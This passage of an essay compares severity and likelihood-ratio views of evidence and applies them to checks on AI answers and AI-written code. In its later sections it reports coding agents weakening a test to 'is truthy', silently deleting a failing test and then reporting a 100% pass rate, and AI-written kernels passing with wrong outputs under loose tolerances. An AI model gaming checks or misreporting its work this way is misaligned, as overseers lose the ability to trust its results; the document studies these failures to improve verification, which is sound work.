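Both sides use the same example to argue about rival claims. Van Dongen and colleagues consider the claim that 90% of swans are white. If the only alternative is that all swans are black, observing one white swan is enough for a stringent test. If the alternative is that fewer than 80% are white, one white swan is weak evidence, and a stringent test needs a large sample. The stringency of a test therefore depends on which alternative the claim is tested against.

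Mayo first answered in a blog post, *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)*. One white swan refutes "all swans are black", but it would be silly to take it as good evidence that 90% of swans are white. She compares this inference to treating one patient successfully and concluding that the treatment works in at least 90% of the population. The 2025 article says that taking data as good evidence for a hypothesis because some rival does much worse, when the two don't cover all the possibilities, is the *fallacy of non-exhaustive contrastivism*.

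Suppose that 3 swans in a sample of 10 are white. The Bayes factor for "90% of swans are white" against "all swans are black" is still infinite. But the sample is about 30,000 times as probable if 30% of swans are white as it is if 90% are. The comparison with "all swans are black" is accurate, but it doesn't show whether 90% is a good estimate.

I don't think the example refutes either side. If a zoo knows that its swans came from one of two flocks, one entirely black and the other 90% white, a single white swan shows that they came from the second. Van Dongen and colleagues are right about that case, but Mayo is right that people usually have no such guarantee, and that someone can make almost any claim look well supported by comparing it with only one weak rival.

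A likelihood ratio can mislead even when the rival hypothesis is reasonable. Suppose the measurements at the water plant average 152.6 degrees. The likelihood ratio for a true mean of 152.6 over one of 150 is about 29, which counts as strong evidence on the scale that van Dongen and colleagues use. If the two means were equally probable beforehand, the probability of 152.6 rises to 0.97. Yet the claim that the true mean is above 152.6 has a severity of only 0.5. The likelihood ratio compares just two temperatures. It leaves out 151.5, for example, which explains the measurements more than half as well as 152.6 does.

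Severity deals with this by using the value in the statistical model that makes a false claim hardest to detect. Unlike a Bayes factor, it doesn't need a prior probability for each value, but it covers only the values in the model. In the review *Error and Inference*, the Bayesian statistician Robert (2011) objects that severity also requires a probability for the data "if the claim were false", so any complaint about missing rivals applies to Mayo as well. He adds that it makes no sense to demand every possible rival, because some model always fits the data perfectly.

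Mayo had already given part of her answer in *Error Statistics and Learning From Error* (1997). She accepts that scientists never have a complete list of hypotheses, and argues that they should look for one kind of error at a time with tests that would probably reveal it if it were present. This makes the task manageable, but somebody still has to think of the errors. If nobody at the factory thinks of the thermostat, neither a likelihood ratio nor a severity calculation will account for it.

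### Choosing the hypothesis or the stopping point

Mayo's other main complaint is that Bayes factors don't account for how people arrived at the hypothesis. In her example, a clinical trial finds that a drug has no benefit. The researchers then search the data for a group of patients, or a way of measuring improvement, that makes the drug look good. The hypothesis they end up with may have a large Bayes factor, but such a search will probably find a favorable result even if the drug is useless, so the hypothesis passes with low severity.

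Bayesians can answer that a hypothesis found this way was improbable to begin with, so even a large Bayes factor may not make it believable. *Severe Testing* replies that the problem is instead that the search makes the test less able to show that the drug doesn't help the patients in question. This would be a problem even if the drug did help them and people had good reason to think so beforehand.

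The stopping point raises a similar issue. If people keep collecting data until a result is significant at the 5% level, and never correct for this, they will eventually succeed even if there is no effect. *Severe Testing* argues that Bayes factors can mislead in the same way. For normally distributed measurements, an average that lies *z* standard errors from the null value has a likelihood ratio of

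$$e^{z^2/2}$$

in favour of the value that fits the data best. With *z* = 2, that is 7.4. With *z* = 3, it is 90. Someone who can go on measuring indefinitely will reach any value of *z* sooner or later.

But this calculation lets the favoured hypothesis move with the data. When people name both hypotheses in advance and each states exact probabilities, there is a limit on how often the ratio can mislead. If the rival is true, the probability of ever reaching a ratio of *c* against it is at most 1/*c*, even for people who check after every measurement and stop as soon as they like the result. Suppose the reagent is harmless, and the factory's managers keep adding batches until the data favour a 6-point loss over no loss by 58 to 1. The probability that they ever get there is at most 1/58. So choosing when to stop does much less damage than choosing the hypothesis afterwards, at least for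 people who use likelihood ratios. *E-values*, a tool for combining the results of several tests, rely on the same limit. *Severe Testing* accepts a limit of this kind but considers it too narrow to be much use, since most real hypotheses cover a range of values.

### A severely tested claim can be improbable

Another objection is that a claim can pass a severe test and still be almost certainly false. Howson (1997) made this argument against Mayo's account in *Error Probabilities in Error* and called her rule of inference unsound. The philosopher Stephen Spielman had raised the same general idea against significance tests in the early 1970s.

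*Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?* (Dethier 2025) gives a standard version of the base-rate problem. One person in 1,000 has a disease. A test misses 5% of the people who have it and gives a positive result for 5% of those who don't. Out of 100,000 people, 95 of the 100 who are ill test positive, and so do 4,995 of the 99,900 who are healthy. The probability that a randomly chosen person who tests positive has the disease is therefore only 95/5,090, or about 0.019. "This person is ill" has passed a test with a severity of 0.95, but anyone who believes it on that basis will, in Howson's words, be "wrong nearly all the time".

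One answer from error statisticians is that their methods are not meant for this case. The person is a random draw from a population with a known rate of disease, so a frequentist can use Bayes' rule too. Spanos (2010), in *Is Frequentist Testing Vulnerable to the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, goes further and denies that the false positive rate of a medical test is an error probability at all, because it describes known frequencies of events rather than what a procedure can teach people about an unknown process. That distinction is hard to maintain for checks on AI answers, since a natural way to estimate a false pass rate is to count the wrong answers that pass. Dethier agrees that classical statistics doesn't commit the fallacy, but for the simpler reason that its founders and textbooks never recommended hypothesis tests for such a problem.

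Mayo also denies that people always want the probability of a hypothesis. *Response to Howson and Laudan* (Mayo, 1997) applies Howson's numbers to Mary, a hypothetical student from a population in which 999 out of 1,000 students are not ready for college. Ready students always pass the admissions test, and unready ones pass 5% of the time. Mary passes, but the probability that she is unready is still 0.98. If she had failed, it would have been 1. The verdict is "unready" either way, so Mayo concludes that Mary never had a chance to show what she can do. If Mary came from a population in which half the students are ready, the same pass would reduce the probability that she is unready to 0.05.

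A later version of the story replaces Mary with Isaac. *Comedy Hour at the Bayesian (Epistemology) Retreat* (2012), a post on Mayo's blog, identifies the error as assuming that because one student in 1,000 in Isaac's town is ready, Isaac is ready with probability 0.001. The philosopher Peter Achinstein granted that this is a fallacy, but only for frequentists.

Both stories are weaker objections to the Bayesian view than they look, because a Bayesian can distinguish evidence from belief. Mary's pass multiplies the odds that she is ready by 20, wherever she comes from, so it is good evidence by its Bayes factor as well as by its severity. But neither measure is enough to decide whether to believe the claim. Believing every claim with a Bayes factor of 20 would be the same mistake as believing every claim with a severity of 0.95.

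Dethier also considers a ticket in a fair lottery with 10,000 tickets. It will almost certainly lose, but someone who believes this only because of the odds would believe it just as firmly about the winning ticket. He uses such cases to argue that people need a method that responds to the truth in order to have knowledge, and that error rates measure whether their method does. He concludes that examples about base rates don't settle the dispute.

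Some statisticians want a method that both controls error rates and measures support. Cella and Martin (2023), in *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances*, rank possible data by their likelihood ratio and then calculate how often data that fit at least as badly would turn up. Each claim gets one number for how plausible it remains and another for how much the data support it, whereas a single probability would have to express both. When the average at the water plant is 152, "above 150" has a plausibility of 1 and a support of 0.95. "Above 153" has a plausibility of 0.32 and a support of 0, so the data neither support it nor rule it out.

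### What each side asks of an AI's check

If an AI proposes a check before anyone has the data, the two sides want nearly the same information. Van Dongen and colleagues would ask which rivals the check can distinguish from the answer, and how well, while Mayo would ask how likely the check would be to expose a wrong answer. Both need the false pass rate for each rival. Because *t*, the probability that a correct answer passes, cannot exceed 1, a check with a likelihood ratio of 58 has at most a 1 in 58 chance of passing a wrong answer, so a high ratio guarantees high severity.

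A high severity does not guarantee a high likelihood ratio. Suppose staff roll a hundred-sided die and count the AI's answer as passed if it shows 100. A wrong answer fails 99% of the time, but so does a right one, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Mayo's first condition, that the data must agree with the claim, is meant to exclude such cases. *Severe Testing* mentions one way to make this condition precise, by requiring that the data be more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. This rules out the die, but it still allows a check that passes right answers 2% of the time and wrong answers 1.7% of the time. That check has a severity of 0.98 and a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. People who accept an AI's checks should therefore ask how often right answers pass, as well as how severe the check is.

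Both sides also agree that confirming a prediction shared by every rival answer is no evidence for the AI's answer. For example, the AI might predict that yields will vary from batch to batch, which they will do whatever is wrong at the factory. The likelihood ratio is then 1, the expected log Bayes factor is 0, and the severity is practically 0.

Error statisticians and those who accept the likelihood principle disagree about checks that the AI chooses after looking at the data. Suppose the factory has already made nine batches with new reagent and nine with old, and the new ones did better by 5 points. The AI reads the records and then proposes comparing these eighteen batches as a check on its answer. An error statistician would say the check has no severity, because the AI knew its answer would pass. Under the likelihood principle, the batches favour a 6-point loss over no loss by about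 400 to 1, regardless of when the AI read the records.

Bayesians would still object to some versions of this. As Robert says, a Bayesian analysis should use the data only once, so the managers can't count the eighteen batches again if they have already taken them into account. If the AI picked these batches out of several hundred because they looked good, the managers also have to consider the probability that such a search would find eighteen like them. Bayesians and error statisticians really disagree about an AI that shows the managers everything and chooses its explanation afterwards. A Bayesian would rely on a low prior probability to count against a far-fetched explanation, but the managers would have to estimate that probability after seeing the data it is supposed to precede. An error statistician would ask for eighteen new batches. If those also do better, both sides will count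 the result as evidence.

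## What kinds of check pass whether or not the answer is true?

A check can pass nearly every answer because a rival answer predicts the same result, because the pass criterion accepts too wide a range of results, or because something trivial satisfies the criterion. Each fault has a simple question that usually exposes it, and people can ask that question before they run the check.

### Predictions that a rival shares

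Suppose the factory's staff clean the production line when they change the reagent, and residue in the line was the real cause of the lost yield. Cleaning alone would then restore the 6 points. Check 2, which compares nine batches of each kind and requires an average rise of 3 points, passes with probability 0.98 whether the old reagent was contaminated or the line was dirty, so the likelihood ratio between these two answers is 1. Making a hundred batches of each kind would bring both probabilities to practically 1, which would make the managers surer that the yield had risen without helping them learn why.

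How much this weakens a pass depends on how plausible the dirty line is. Say the managers give the contaminated reagent a probability of 0.5, the dirty line 0.1, and causes that neither change would affect 0.4. The average false pass rate is then

$$f = \frac{0.1 \times 0.98 + 0.4 \times 0.017}{0.5} \approx 0.21$$

and a pass raises the probability of the AI's answer to 0.82, compared with 0.98 when nobody touched the line. Unlimited batches would raise it only to 0.83, because they eliminate the other causes but leave the reagent and the dirty line at five to one.

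The question to ask about any proposed check is what else would make it pass. The managers can answer it by writing down how much each possible cause would make the yield rise after each change they could make:

| Change | Contaminated reagent | Dirty line | Faulty thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| New reagent and cleaned line | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| New reagent only | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Cleaned line only | 0 | 6 | 0 |

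The staff made the change in the top row, where two causes would produce the same rise. They could tell the causes apart by changing only the reagent, or by cleaning the line before making both sets of batches. Cleaning the line first needs no extra batches and brings the false pass rate against the dirty line back to 0.017.

In a 1964 article in *Science*, the biophysicist John Platt recommended this kind of planning, which he called *strong inference*. Researchers list alternative hypotheses, run an experiment in which every possible result would rule out at least one of them, and repeat the process with those that remain. Platt suggested asking anyone who proposes a hypothesis which experiment could disprove it, and anyone who proposes an experiment which hypothesis it could disprove. The method works best when the hypotheses exclude each other and the results are clear. If the reagent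 was contaminated and the line was also dirty, for example, changing only the reagent would restore part of the yield, and the managers might wrongly stop investigating.

### Predictive irrelevance

The rule behind these examples is the *principle of predictive irrelevance*. Data that rival models predicted equally well don't change the models' relative plausibility. *The Principle of Predictive Irrelevance* (Wagenmakers, Lee and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two weather forecasters. One gives overcast skies a probability of 25% and the other 10%, but both give rain 5%. If the day is overcast, that favours the first forecaster by 2.5 to 1. If it rains, the day provides no information about which forecaster is better. In the same way, when a pass is equally likely under two answers, passing the check is no evidence for one over the other, even if the answers disagree about many other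 things.

The same data can also settle one question without bearing on another. In another of their examples, a magician's coin is either fair or rigged with the same face on both sides. If it is rigged, two heads and two tails are equally likely. The coin lands tails. Tails had a probability of one half whether or not the coin was rigged, so the toss is no evidence that it is, but it proves that if the coin is rigged, it has two tails. Similarly, the batches from the cleaned line are good evidence that the changes worked but no evidence about which of them did.

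A significance test can hide this problem because it compares the data only with "no effect". Suppose a coin lands tails 540 times in 1,000 tosses, which is significantly more than half (two-sided *p* ≈ 0.012). This result is almost exactly as probable if the coin is fair as it is if the coin's bias could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. Wagenmakers and colleagues prove that the ratio of these two probabilities, the Bayes factor, can stay close to 1 indefinitely as tosses accumulate, while the *p*-value approaches zero. An error statistician would still say that "the coin favours tails" has passed with a severity of 0.99. That claim is narrower than "the bias could be anything", and an AI that proposes a significance test should say which of the two it means.

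### Assumptions behind the prediction

Meehl's point that predictions also depend on auxiliary assumptions goes back to the physicist Pierre Duhem in the early twentieth century. People usually bring it up after a prediction fails, to blame an assumption instead of the hypothesis. But Nalborczyk, in the first part of *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, points out that people can explain a success in the same way.

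Meehl sorted these assumptions into kinds in a 1990 paper. The reading notes *Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025) list them as supplementary theories, assumptions about instruments, the assumption that nothing else is at work, and the description of the experimental conditions. The dirty line violates the assumption that nothing else is at work. If staff instead recalibrate the yield gauge between the two sets of batches so that it reads 4 points higher, an assumption about instruments fails, and Check 2 passes a harmless reagent with probability 0.76.

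Other false assumptions, such as that the new reagent is clean, mainly make right answers fail. The assumptions worth verifying before trusting a pass are therefore those for which the check would still pass if both the assumption and the answer were false.

Blaming a failure on the check's assumptions also makes the check easier to pass. If staff blame a failure of Check 1 on faulty equipment and rerun it once, a wrong answer passes with probability 0.75 instead of 0.50. Meehl thought defending a theory this way was reasonable only if the theory had already predicted things that would have been improbable without it. An answer that an AI has just proposed has no record of such predictions.

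### Does an algorithm predict what it is supposed to predict?

Predictive algorithms are commonly evaluated with checks that both a sound algorithm and a faulty one would pass. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) mentions an admissions algorithm at St George's Medical School that had learned from past decisions to screen out women and racial minorities. Comparing such an algorithm with past decisions can't expose the fault, because it will agree with them whether it recognises the good applicants whom staff admitted or has picked up the staff's prejudices.

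Coston proposes a test for whether an algorithm predicts its intended target better than something it should not be predicting. The idea comes partly from negative controls, in which researchers look for an effect where it should be absent, such as by cleaning the line while keeping the old reagent. The evaluator chooses some outcomes that reasonably represent the target, such as grades, and an impermissible one, such as race. For each outcome, the evaluator converts the algorithm's scores into calibrated probabilities and measures the prediction error for every person. The algorithm passes if the impermissible outcome tends to have larger errors, by more than chance would explain, and any other result is inconclusive.

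Coston tried this on a model that predicts first-year law school grades from admission test scores and undergraduate grades. The model passed for gender but not for race, which was the best predicted of four outcomes for 91% of people. A version that Coston had trained to hide race did not pass either.

The 91% is weaker evidence than it looks, because 93% of the people in the data are white. After calibration, a score that carries no information would give everyone a 93% probability of being white. The error measure is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. For every white person, this would be 0.07 for race, compared with 0.69 for first-year grades, which are split at the median. The score would therefore seem to predict race better than it predicts first-year grades for 93% of people. Coston says calibration prevents differences in base rates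 from distorting the comparison, but this example suggests that calibration can introduce that distortion.

A model that tracks race and a useless one could both produce the 91% figure, so it has the same fault the procedure is meant to find. A better reason for concern is that the model scores a randomly chosen white person above a randomly chosen non-white person 89% of the time, but scores someone with above-median first-year grades above someone with below-median grades only 63% of the time. These two figures don't depend on how common each group is.

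Coston also tested COMPAS, a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, on data from Broward County, Florida. The test did not establish that the score predicts re-arrest better than it predicts being under 25. The same comparison with race narrowly missed the significance threshold, with a *p*-value of 0.0255 where 0.025 was needed.

### Tolerances that are too wide

Check 1 counts any rise in yield as a pass, so if the reagent is harmless, the chance of a pass (*f*) stays at 0.5 however many batches of each kind the factory makes. More batches bring the chance of a pass when the answer is true (*t*) closer to 1, but the likelihood ratio, *t*/*f*, can't exceed 2. A pass therefore can't raise a probability of 0.5 above 0.67.

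Real checks of this kind are often worse, because two deliveries of reagent are seldom exactly alike. Suppose the old reagent isn't contaminated, but the new one happens to give half a point more. The AI's answer is wrong, and its false pass rate now depends on the number of batches:

| Batches of each kind | Any rise, no real difference | Any rise, real difference of 0.5 points | Rise of 3 points or more, real difference of 0.5 points |
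|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.88 | practically 0 |

When a check requires only that a difference lie in the predicted direction, more data make a false pass more likely. Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, described this as a paradox, because better data make a theory's test harder to pass in physics but easier to pass in psychology. Physicists usually predict a number, so better measurements narrow the range of results that agree with the theory. Psychologists mostly predict only a direction. If nearly all the groups they compare differ at least slightly, a precise enough study will find a significant difference, and a worthless theory has about a 50% chance of having predicted its direction.

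Meehl had evidence that small differences are everywhere. In samples of thousands of people, males and females differed significantly on 507 of the 550 items in a personality questionnaire. He also found that the shop courses boys preferred at school were related to which Lutheran synod they belonged to. So an AI that predicts a positive correlation between two variables in a large dataset may have about an even chance of being right, whatever its reasons.

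Meehl's 1990 paper proposes an index that gives more credit to narrower predictions. As Witte, Stanciu and Zenker (2022), in *Predicted as observed?*, restate it, the index multiplies the closeness of the result by the intolerance of the prediction:

$$C_i = \left(1 - \frac{D}{S}\right) \times \left(1 - \frac{I}{S}\right)$$

*S* is the width of the range of results that were plausible beforehand, *I* is the width of the predicted range, and *D* is the distance from the result to the nearest edge of the predicted range, or zero if the result falls inside it. For example, if any change in yield from −10 to +10 points was plausible, *S* is 20.

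| Prediction | Observed change | Closeness | Intolerance | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rise | +4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| A rise of 5 to 7 | +6 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| A rise of 5 to 7 | +4 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.86 |
| A rise of exactly 6 | −4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |

A tight prediction that narrowly misses scores much higher than a loose one that comes true. Meehl intended this, because he wanted to know how close a theory had come as well as whether it had passed. With a range centred on zero, a prediction of direction alone can never score above 0.5, as Nalborczyk also notes. But the last row shows that a precise prediction can get the direction wrong and score just as well. The index leaves out random variation by design, and it doesn't account for rival explanations. The dirty line also predicts a rise of 6 points, so it would score the same 0.90 as the contaminated reagent. The index can help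 people notice a loose tolerance, but it can't replace a false pass rate.

### AI-written code that passes with the wrong numbers

Numerical tolerances have let wrong AI-written programs pass. A *GPU kernel* is a small program that carries out one operation on a graphics processor. KernelBench, a widely used benchmark for AI-written kernels, runs each kernel on random inputs and accepts it if its output is close enough to a reference program's. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) uses a low-precision format, for which the tolerance is 0.01, and reports that an output of all zeros passes on 4 of 60 problems.

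One of these problems is softmax, which converts each row of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The rows in the benchmark have 393,216 entries, so a typical correct share is about 0.0000025, thousands of times smaller than the tolerance of 0.01. One AI-written kernel applied softmax separately to chunks of 1,024 entries. Its rows added up to 384 instead of 1, but it passed because its numbers were still far below the tolerance. The researchers considered it their best result for two days. Another kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output and got credit for a 283-fold speedup. The researchers investigated it only because that speed was physically impossible.

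Asking how wrong an answer could be and still pass exposes a loose tolerance. Agarwal and colleagues now measure errors relative to the size of the correct output, check how much of the output the kernel has written, and check known properties, such as softmax rows adding up to 1. Any one of these checks would have caught both kernels. The mistake is easy to make. In the first draft of Agarwal and colleagues' own benchmark, the largest correct output for one problem was only 1.25 times the tolerance.

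A stricter tolerance lowers *f*, but it can also lower *t*, because a correct kernel may add up numbers in a different order from the reference program, and rounding then produces slightly different results. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) argues that KernelBench's tolerance of 0.0001 for standard-precision numbers is too strict for operations that add up very many of them, and recommends 0.001.

In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) planted nine faults of a kind that language models make, such as leaving out a factor of one half or a square root. All nine faulty kernels passed a check like those in the benchmarks. Since Sarkar planted the faults, this doesn't show how common they are. According to *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026), Sarkar then fitted a separate tolerance to each operation. Detections of planted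 faults rose from 1,805 to 2,034 out of 2,467, while false alarms on correct kernels rose from 0 to 20 out of 1,882. The likelihood ratio for a pass rose from 3.7 to about 5.6, still far below that of the factory's Check 2.

Tolerance explains only some of these false passes. One of Sarkar's faulty softmax kernels goes wrong only when the row length doesn't divide evenly into the blocks the kernel processes. It failed 13 of 30 tests with varied shapes and none of 10 with regular ones. On the regular shapes, the right and wrong programs produce the same output, so no tolerance could distinguish them.

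Shah and Shrestha found more evidence that the choice of inputs matters. They ran stricter checks on 2,638 AI-written kernels that a public system had already accepted, and 39.5% failed at least one check that involves no tolerance. Most of the kernels that failed had returned an ordinary number where the reference program returned infinity or "not a number". Without the check for that fault, the share falls to 8.7%. Shah and Shrestha count it as a fault because each kernel was supposed to be a drop-in replacement for a specific program, though people could object that the kernels were never meant to handle such inputs. Whether the true figure is nearer 9% or 40% depends on what users need from the kernels, but ordinary random inputs would not have revealed this fault at any tolerance.

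### Criteria that are trivially satisfied

A check is *vacuous* if it passes whatever the answer says. The term comes from model checking, in which a program determines whether a design, such as that of a computer chip, satisfies a logical formula. If no request ever occurs in a design, the formula "every request receives a reply" is true of it, and so is "every request destroys the chip". A formula passes vacuously if engineers could replace some part of it with anything and get the same verdict. In the 1990s, Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM reported that about 20% of formulas typically passed vacuously when engineers first ran them on a new hardware design.

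An AI could easily propose a check like this for the factory. Suppose the rule is that if a chemical assay finds contamination in the old reagent, the yield must rise by at least 3 points in the nine-batch comparison. The assay detects real contamination 90% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If it finds nothing, the rule holds automatically. Assuming that errors in the assay and in the yields are independent,

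$$t = 0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.98 = 0.98, \qquad f = 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.017 = 0.95$$

The likelihood ratio is only 1.03, so a pass raises the probability that the AI's answer is true from 0.5 to 0.51. Nearly all the false passes occur when the assay finds nothing, which should have counted against the answer. If the measurements stay the same but a pass requires both a positive assay and the rise in yield, *t* falls to 0.88, but *f* falls to 0.00085 and the likelihood ratio is about 1,000.

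People can find this fault by asking whether a blank answer would pass. The kernel that outputs only zeros is one example. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) gives another, written in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier proves that a program meets its specification. The program is supposed to return all the elements that two arrays have in common. Its specification requires every element of the result to be in both arrays, and Dafny verifies the program. But if someone deletes the part that adds elements to the result, the program always returns an empty list, and Dafny still verifies it because an empty list has no elements that could break the rule.

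Both proofs are correct. The specification would reject a program that returned an element found in only one array, but it accepts one that leaves out shared elements. Amaral and colleagues repair it by also requiring the result to include every element found in both arrays. In Dafny, this means changing an "if" to an "if and only if" and adding a condition that helps the verifier complete the proof. They also cite a study of three real, formally verified distributed systems that found 16 faults, some caused by incorrect or incomplete specifications.

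A strict check can also become trivial if the AI is allowed to edit it. Lee (2026), in *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, examined 300 reports from a group of AI agents that wrote and repaired tests for a business application's user interface. One test required a value to equal 5. On the fourth repair attempt, an agent changed the requirement to "is truthy", which in practice accepts any number except zero. If a faulty program displayed one of the other nine digits at random, the new test would pass it eight times out of nine, while the original never would.

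In another case, an agent repeatedly failed to repair a test of page navigation and then deleted it without saying so. The final report gave a pass rate of 100% for the tests that remained. Lee doesn't estimate how often such cases happen. He attributes them to the agents not knowing what each test was for, since the only feedback they received was whether it passed. He recommends that a person review any change to what a test requires or to which tests are run. When an expected value really is out of date, the repair is to replace the 5 with the new correct value.

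## How often do tests written by coding agents miss the error?

Lee's cases show that coding agents can ruin a good test, but not how often they write tests that would miss an error. Software is the best place to measure this because researchers can rerun a test on a program they know is wrong. A *coding agent* is an AI system that reads and edits a program's files and runs commands. Given a bug report, it writes a *patch*, a set of changes meant to fix the bug, and usually tests the patched program before it finishes. The original program can then serve as a *planted wrong answer*, an answer that people know is wrong and use to see whether a check rejects it. If a test also passes on the original program, passing on the patched one is no evidence that the bug is gone.

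### Replaying an agent's tests on the buggy program

Xu and Wu (2026) carried out such replays on a large scale in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol 110 bugs from 64 open-source projects and, over 643 runs, recorded the 3,730 checks it ran after it began editing the program. Some were tests the agent had just written, and others were existing tests it chose to run. Xu and Wu separated each test from the agent's changes to the program, then reran it on the original buggy program, the agent's patched program and the developers' fixed version.

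One example of the problem is a bug in how a program formats dates for different countries. The agent changes the program and writes a test that checks whether the output is text. The test passes, but the program had always returned text, so the test would also have passed before the change, and passing shows only that the change didn't stop the program from returning text.

Of the 3,730 checks, 2,548 passed on the patched program and gave usable results on the other two versions:

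| Buggy program | Developers' fix | Number of passes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | 1,007 | 39.5% |
| Fails | Fails | 370 | 14.5% |
| Passes | Passes | 1,141 | 44.8% |
| Passes | Fails | 30 | 1.2% |

The last two rows add up to 46.0%. These checks have a severity of zero against the possibility that the bug is still there, unchanged. Most of them test a different claim, that the patch hasn't broken something that used to work, and developers have good reason to want that tested too. But it is a mistake for an agent, or a person reading its report, to count a pass on these checks as evidence that the bug is fixed.

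Agents often ran both kinds of check in one run, so the 46.0% doesn't show how often they finished without any relevant evidence. In 23.8% of the runs where the agent worked undisturbed, it ended with a patch and at least one passing check, but none of the passing checks could distinguish the patched program from the buggy one. In another 72.9% of the undisturbed runs, at least one passing check failed on the buggy program.

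Both headline figures could be somewhat inaccurate for agents in ordinary use. About two thirds of the 643 runs came from an experiment in which the agent received messages about its tests. These messages probably improved the tests, so the 46.0% may be too low for agents that don't receive them. On the other hand, Xu and Wu left out anything the agent ran before its first edit, so a test that reproduced the bug at the start and was never repeated would not be counted.

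The 370 checks in the second row of the table have a different fault. They correctly fail on the buggy program, but they also fail on the developers' own fix, typically because they depend on some detail of how the agent wrote its patch. They make up 26.9% of the checks that failed on the buggy program. Anyone who used them to judge other patches would reject correct ones.

Runs with better evidence were more likely to fix the bug. When Xu and Wu predicted which runs would succeed, they ranked a successful run above an unsuccessful one 69% of the time if they included the quality of the evidence, compared with 52% if they didn't. This doesn't show that better evidence caused the success, since a bug that is easy to understand may be easy both to test for and to fix.

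### Telling the agent that its test proves nothing

Replaying a check on the buggy program takes little time, so Xu and Wu tried giving agents the result during the task. They ran every bug twice under each of three conditions. In the first, the agent received no messages. In the second, it received a generic reminder after each new pass that a passing check may cover only part of the problem. In the third, the agent also learned from the message whether its check passed on the buggy program.

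| | No message | Generic reminder | Result of the replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended with passes but none relevant to the bug | 23.8% | 21.4% | 13.6% |
| Runs with at least one pass relevant to the bug | 72.9% | 75.8% | 83.2% |
| Runs that fixed the bug | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.8% |

The replay result cut the share of runs that ended without relevant evidence by 7.8 percentage points compared with the reminder (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9). Before the experiment, Xu and Wu had set 10 points as the smallest effect that would matter in practice. The effect is very probably real, but it may or may not be large enough to matter in practice. The replays took little computing time, with a median of 11 seconds per run.

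The agents fixed only slightly more bugs, possibly because many of the patches were already right, so a better test only confirmed them. That confirmation would still help people decide which patches to trust, though the experiment didn't measure this.

The benefit of the replay result may also be specific to one model. On a subset of 20 bugs, GPT-5.6-terra ended 40.5% of its undisturbed runs without relevant evidence, compared with 18.9% for GPT-5.6-sol. The generic reminder alone reduced terra's figure by 7.5 percentage points, and adding the replay result had no detectable further effect. When Xu and Wu made GPT-5.6-sol write a plan first and go through a verification phase before submitting, only 8.3% of undisturbed runs ended without relevant evidence, which left little for either message to improve. These follow-up experiments were small, and their confidence intervals are too wide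 to rule out a substantial effect in either direction.

### Can the tests tell right patches from wrong ones?

A test that fails on the buggy program can still accept a wrong patch, such as one that fixes the bug for one kind of input but not for another. Finding out how tests handle such patches requires realistic wrong answers. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 82,579 patches that coding agents had written for 619 programming tasks, mostly bug reports. Official tests for each task accept 27,749 of the patches and reject the other 54,830. Lu and colleagues then asked agents to write a *test suite* for each task, a set of tests that a patch has to pass in full, and ran every suite on the buggy program, a reference fix and all the patches for that task.

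GPT-5.6-sol's suites rejected 88.57% of the wrong patches, the highest share of any agent, but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. The two rates give a rough likelihood ratio for a pass:

$$\frac{t}{f} \ge \frac{0.5020}{1 - 0.8857} = \frac{0.5020}{0.1143} \approx 4.4$$

If a patch has a 0.5 probability of being correct, passing the tests raises that to at least 0.81. A pass is stronger evidence than passing the factory's Check 1, whose ratio was 1.8, but far weaker than passing Check 2, whose ratio was 58. Although the suite is strict, a failure lowers the probability only from 0.5 to about 0.36, and discarding every patch that failed would also discard up to half of the correct ones.

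| Agent's model | Wrong patches rejected | Right patches accepted | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Tasks with every verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 88.57% | 50.20% | at least 4.4 | 9.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.74% | 62.19% | at least 3.8 | 7.92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.91% | 66.76% | at least 4.7 | 7.11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 82.53% | 49.36% | at least 2.8 | 4.52% |
| Kimi-K3 | 80.24% | 40.64% | at least 2.1 | 5.98% |

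The last column counts tasks on which the suite failed on the buggy program, passed on the reference fix, accepted every correct patch and rejected every wrong one. With an average of 133 patches per task, this standard is very demanding, so a low score doesn't mean the tests are useless. The gap between this score and an easier one is more informative. GPT-5.6-sol's suites failed on the buggy program and passed on the reference fix for 59.29% of tasks, which would put them in the top row of Xu and Wu's table, but on most of those tasks they still accepted at least one wrong patch or rejected at least one correct one.

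The likelihood ratios are minimums because Lu and colleagues count test runs that crash, time out or give unstable results as neither accepting nor rejecting a patch. The 11.43% of wrong patches that GPT-5.6-sol's suites didn't reject therefore include some that the suites accepted and some whose runs were unresolved. If half were unresolved, the ratio would be about 8.8. Agents may differ in how many unresolved runs they produce, so the column can't be used to rank them.

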